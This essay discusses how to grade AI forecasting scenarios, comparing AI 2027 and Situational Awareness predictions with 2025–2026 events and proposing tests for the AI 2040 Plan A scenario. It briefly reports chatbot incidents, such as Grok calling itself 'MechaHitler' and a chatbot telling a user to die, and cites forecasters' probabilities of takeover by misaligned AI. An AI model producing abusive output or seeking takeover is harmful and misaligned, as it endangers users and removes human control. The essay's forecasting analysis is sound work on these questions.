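The AI Futures Project compared two of AI 2027's predictions with a survey of other people's forecasts of AI progress for 2025. Like AI 2027, the respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, expecting a score of 88% by the end of the year when the actual figure was 81%. They also expected only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned, whereas AI 2027 was close on OpenAI's. Albright's panel had no such comparison when it graded Kahn and Wiener.

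The team judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. AI agents that order food or edit spreadsheets appeared in mid-2025 and struggled to attract users, as predicted. The team acknowledged that a passage about how companies train AI was an easy prediction because it was already true at publication. It also conceded that the leading American companies were zero to two months apart, not the predicted three to nine.

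Other predictions were harder to judge. AI 2027 said that by late 2025 there would no longer be incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a chatbot telling a user to die. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote had limited the prediction to behaviour that users had not prompted. The Grok incident was partly prompted, so the team called it a potential counterexample, though a critic would probably have counted the prediction as wrong.

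### Five months ahead

Nine months later the same team reached a very different verdict. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) reported that the speed-up of AI research by AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. The team therefore used a speedup of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which is 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale. The scenario doesn't reach that speedup until about April 2027.

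The estimate is rough. METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3. By the same arithmetic, AI's contribution could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4. At the low end, the five-month lead could disappear.

The two verdicts can both be right. In February the team averaged many measures of what happened in 2025, and AI's help with research was one of the areas running behind. In November, almost a year further on, it looked at that area alone. That area matters most because the scenario depends on AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. If that doesn't happen, getting OpenAI's revenue right hardly matters.

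The November result also reflects badly on the team's forecasting model. Less than three months earlier, even the version with Kokotajlo's more aggressive assumptions had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. So the 2025 story was closer to events on this point than the more careful model of 2026. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but had not settled on one. They now think AI will probably be able to replace all of a company's AI researchers sometime in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. In February they had expected that it would be hard to be very confident either way even at the end of the year.

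### Other graders

An independent reader who works on AI in Hamburg has been tracking 53 predictions from AI 2027 and published a tally in spring 2026.

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The tracker's headline is that 27 of the 53, or 51%, are confirmed, ahead or on track. The share rises to 61% without the nine that nobody can test yet, and to 87% without the "emerging" ones as well, for which the evidence is still unclear. All three percentages are correct, so a reviewer should choose the denominator before counting.

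Counting "ahead" as a success is also generous. The scenario places an AI system with exceptional hacking skills in early 2027, and the tracker's author thinks Claude Mythos Preview reached that point about a year earlier. An official who had planned around the scenario's date would have been caught unprepared, just as if the scenario had described no such system.

The tracker covers security and politics as well as capability, and its author found that many of the risks in the scenario were arriving before the general abilities that were supposed to produce them. The team's own grading could hardly have shown this, since most of its 15 figures measure computing power, money and test scores. The finding concerns causes as well as timing, because if dangerous hacking ability can come from ordinary improvements in coding, governments have less warning than the scenario implies.

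Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, an essay from June 2024, made a forecast similar to AI 2027's without telling it as a story. A scorecard published two years later covered eight of the essay's main predictions. The grader marked three as on track, including rapid growth in AI spending, two as open, two as too early to grade and one as wrong. The prediction marked wrong was that open models would fade while American companies kept a lasting lead through secret methods. Chinese models that anyone could download were only about three to six months behind.

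A reader disputed the verdict, arguing that open models were still far enough behind for the leading companies to have an advantage. Both positions have some merit, because Aschenbrenner could have meant that the very best models would stay private, which they have. The grader interpreted the essay as a careful reader would have in 2024, and promised to reopen the question if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two generations of models. Stating that condition in advance makes it harder to change the grade later to suit a conclusion.

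The essay got one of eight predictions wrong, but much of its advice depended on that prediction. It said America should lock down its AI laboratories so that rivals could not catch up, and that advice is much weaker if rivals can nearly catch up anyway. A simple count of right and wrong predictions gives this one the same weight as the one about spending.

### Grading scenarios that are not forecasts

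The pace multiplier needs a single path with dates, so it makes little sense for a set of scenarios like the British one. Using the multiplier also means assuming that the scenario has the right events in the right order and that only the speed is in doubt.

For an exploratory set, reviewers can instead check when events pass an end point, as events passed the bottom of the first British range. They can also test the reasons given for differences between scenarios. For example, the Government Office for Science says job losses are lower in Augmented Growth than in Transformation Economy partly because of shortages of computing power. If AI becomes as capable as it is in those two scenarios, a reviewer can compare firms with plenty of computing power to firms without it. If both groups cut staff at the same rate, the explanation is wrong, whichever scenario Britain ends up resembling.

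If no crash occurred, any average score across the Citrini memo's dated events would be low, which is unfair to a story about an improbable event. A reviewer can check the memo's early causal steps without waiting for a crash. For instance, published accounts will show whether software companies that lose income lay off staff and spend the savings on AI. If they hire instead, or keep the savings, the loop that drives the crisis does not start.

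A reviewer who averages the grades for everything in the memo gives the invented share index as much weight as the loop. It would be better to give the most weight to the claims the conclusion depends on.

### How to judge Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* contains both recommendations and forecasts, and identifies which are which. The AI Futures Project recommends the plan but does not expect it to happen, though it does predict the effects the plan would have. The 2029 agreement between America and China is therefore not a forecast, but the economic boom that follows it is a conditional forecast.

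*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, puts the writers' own estimate of the chance of Plan A "or something like it" at 5 to 20%. Hamamoto, citing a supplement to the scenario, reports a range of 3 to 15% across five of the writers, and 25 to 50% for a race at nearly full speed. So they think there is at least an 80% chance that nobody carries out the plan. If nobody does, that won't be evidence against the plan's quality, and it will be slight evidence that the writers understand politics.

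A reviewer in that world could still check the years before the agreement. In the story, AI becomes the biggest issue of the 2028 American election, the two governments agree in 2029, and without the agreement AI would have fully automated AI research in 2030. Lifland and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the scenario, now expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027. If they are right, the 2029 agreement would come roughly two years too late.

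The plan's dates were therefore out of date within four months. The recommendation may still hold, since the same November post calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. But Alexander estimates on Astral Codex Ten that the technology for checking what happens inside a rival's data centres would take one or two years to get ready. If Plan A started in 2027, that technology would already have to be ready, or the plan would have to rely on cruder methods, such as inspectors and declared lists of chips.

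If governments try something similar, a reviewer should grade other countries' behaviour rather than America's. Alexander explains that America makes only good choices in the story by design, while other countries act in their own interests and try to thwart America when that benefits them. An American blunder would therefore not count against the scenario, but China's refusal of a fair offer of mutual inspection would, because the writers claim that China would accept one.

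If the plan goes ahead in full, its numbers become testable. In the story, each side is confident by the end of 2029 that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power, and the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032. A reviewer will need a dated copy of the scenario, because its authors keep revising the website. 80,000 Hours reports that only 8% of Americans in the scenario still have jobs in 2036–37, but Hamamoto, who reread the site in October, gives an employment rate of 17% in 2038. Either the authors changed the figure or the two numbers measure different things.

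The most important claim will be the hardest to check. Hamamoto reports that Lifland gives humanity a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI if governments attempt Plan A from 2029, and a 25% chance if they race. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even with the plan. A critic who thinks AI is much safer might put the chance of avoiding a takeover at 97% with the plan and 95% without it.

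| What happens | Lifland's probability | Critic's probability | Support for the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments race, no takeover | 25% | 95% | 3.8 to 1 |
| Governments adopt Plan A, no takeover | 72% | 97% | 1.3 to 1 |

A race that ended safely would be fairly strong evidence for the critic. A safe ending under Plan A would be little evidence for either view, so it would not show that the plan had been necessary.

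In *Plan A*, a post published the day after the scenario, Larsen (2026) asks for many competing scenarios, both predictions and recommendations. He suspects that plans nobody has played out in detail are more likely to hide contradictions. If supporters of racing, or of regulation in America alone, wrote out their plans year by year now, in the same detail as the scenario, a reviewer in 2030 could compare how well each had understood the late 2020s, even though governments can follow only one path.
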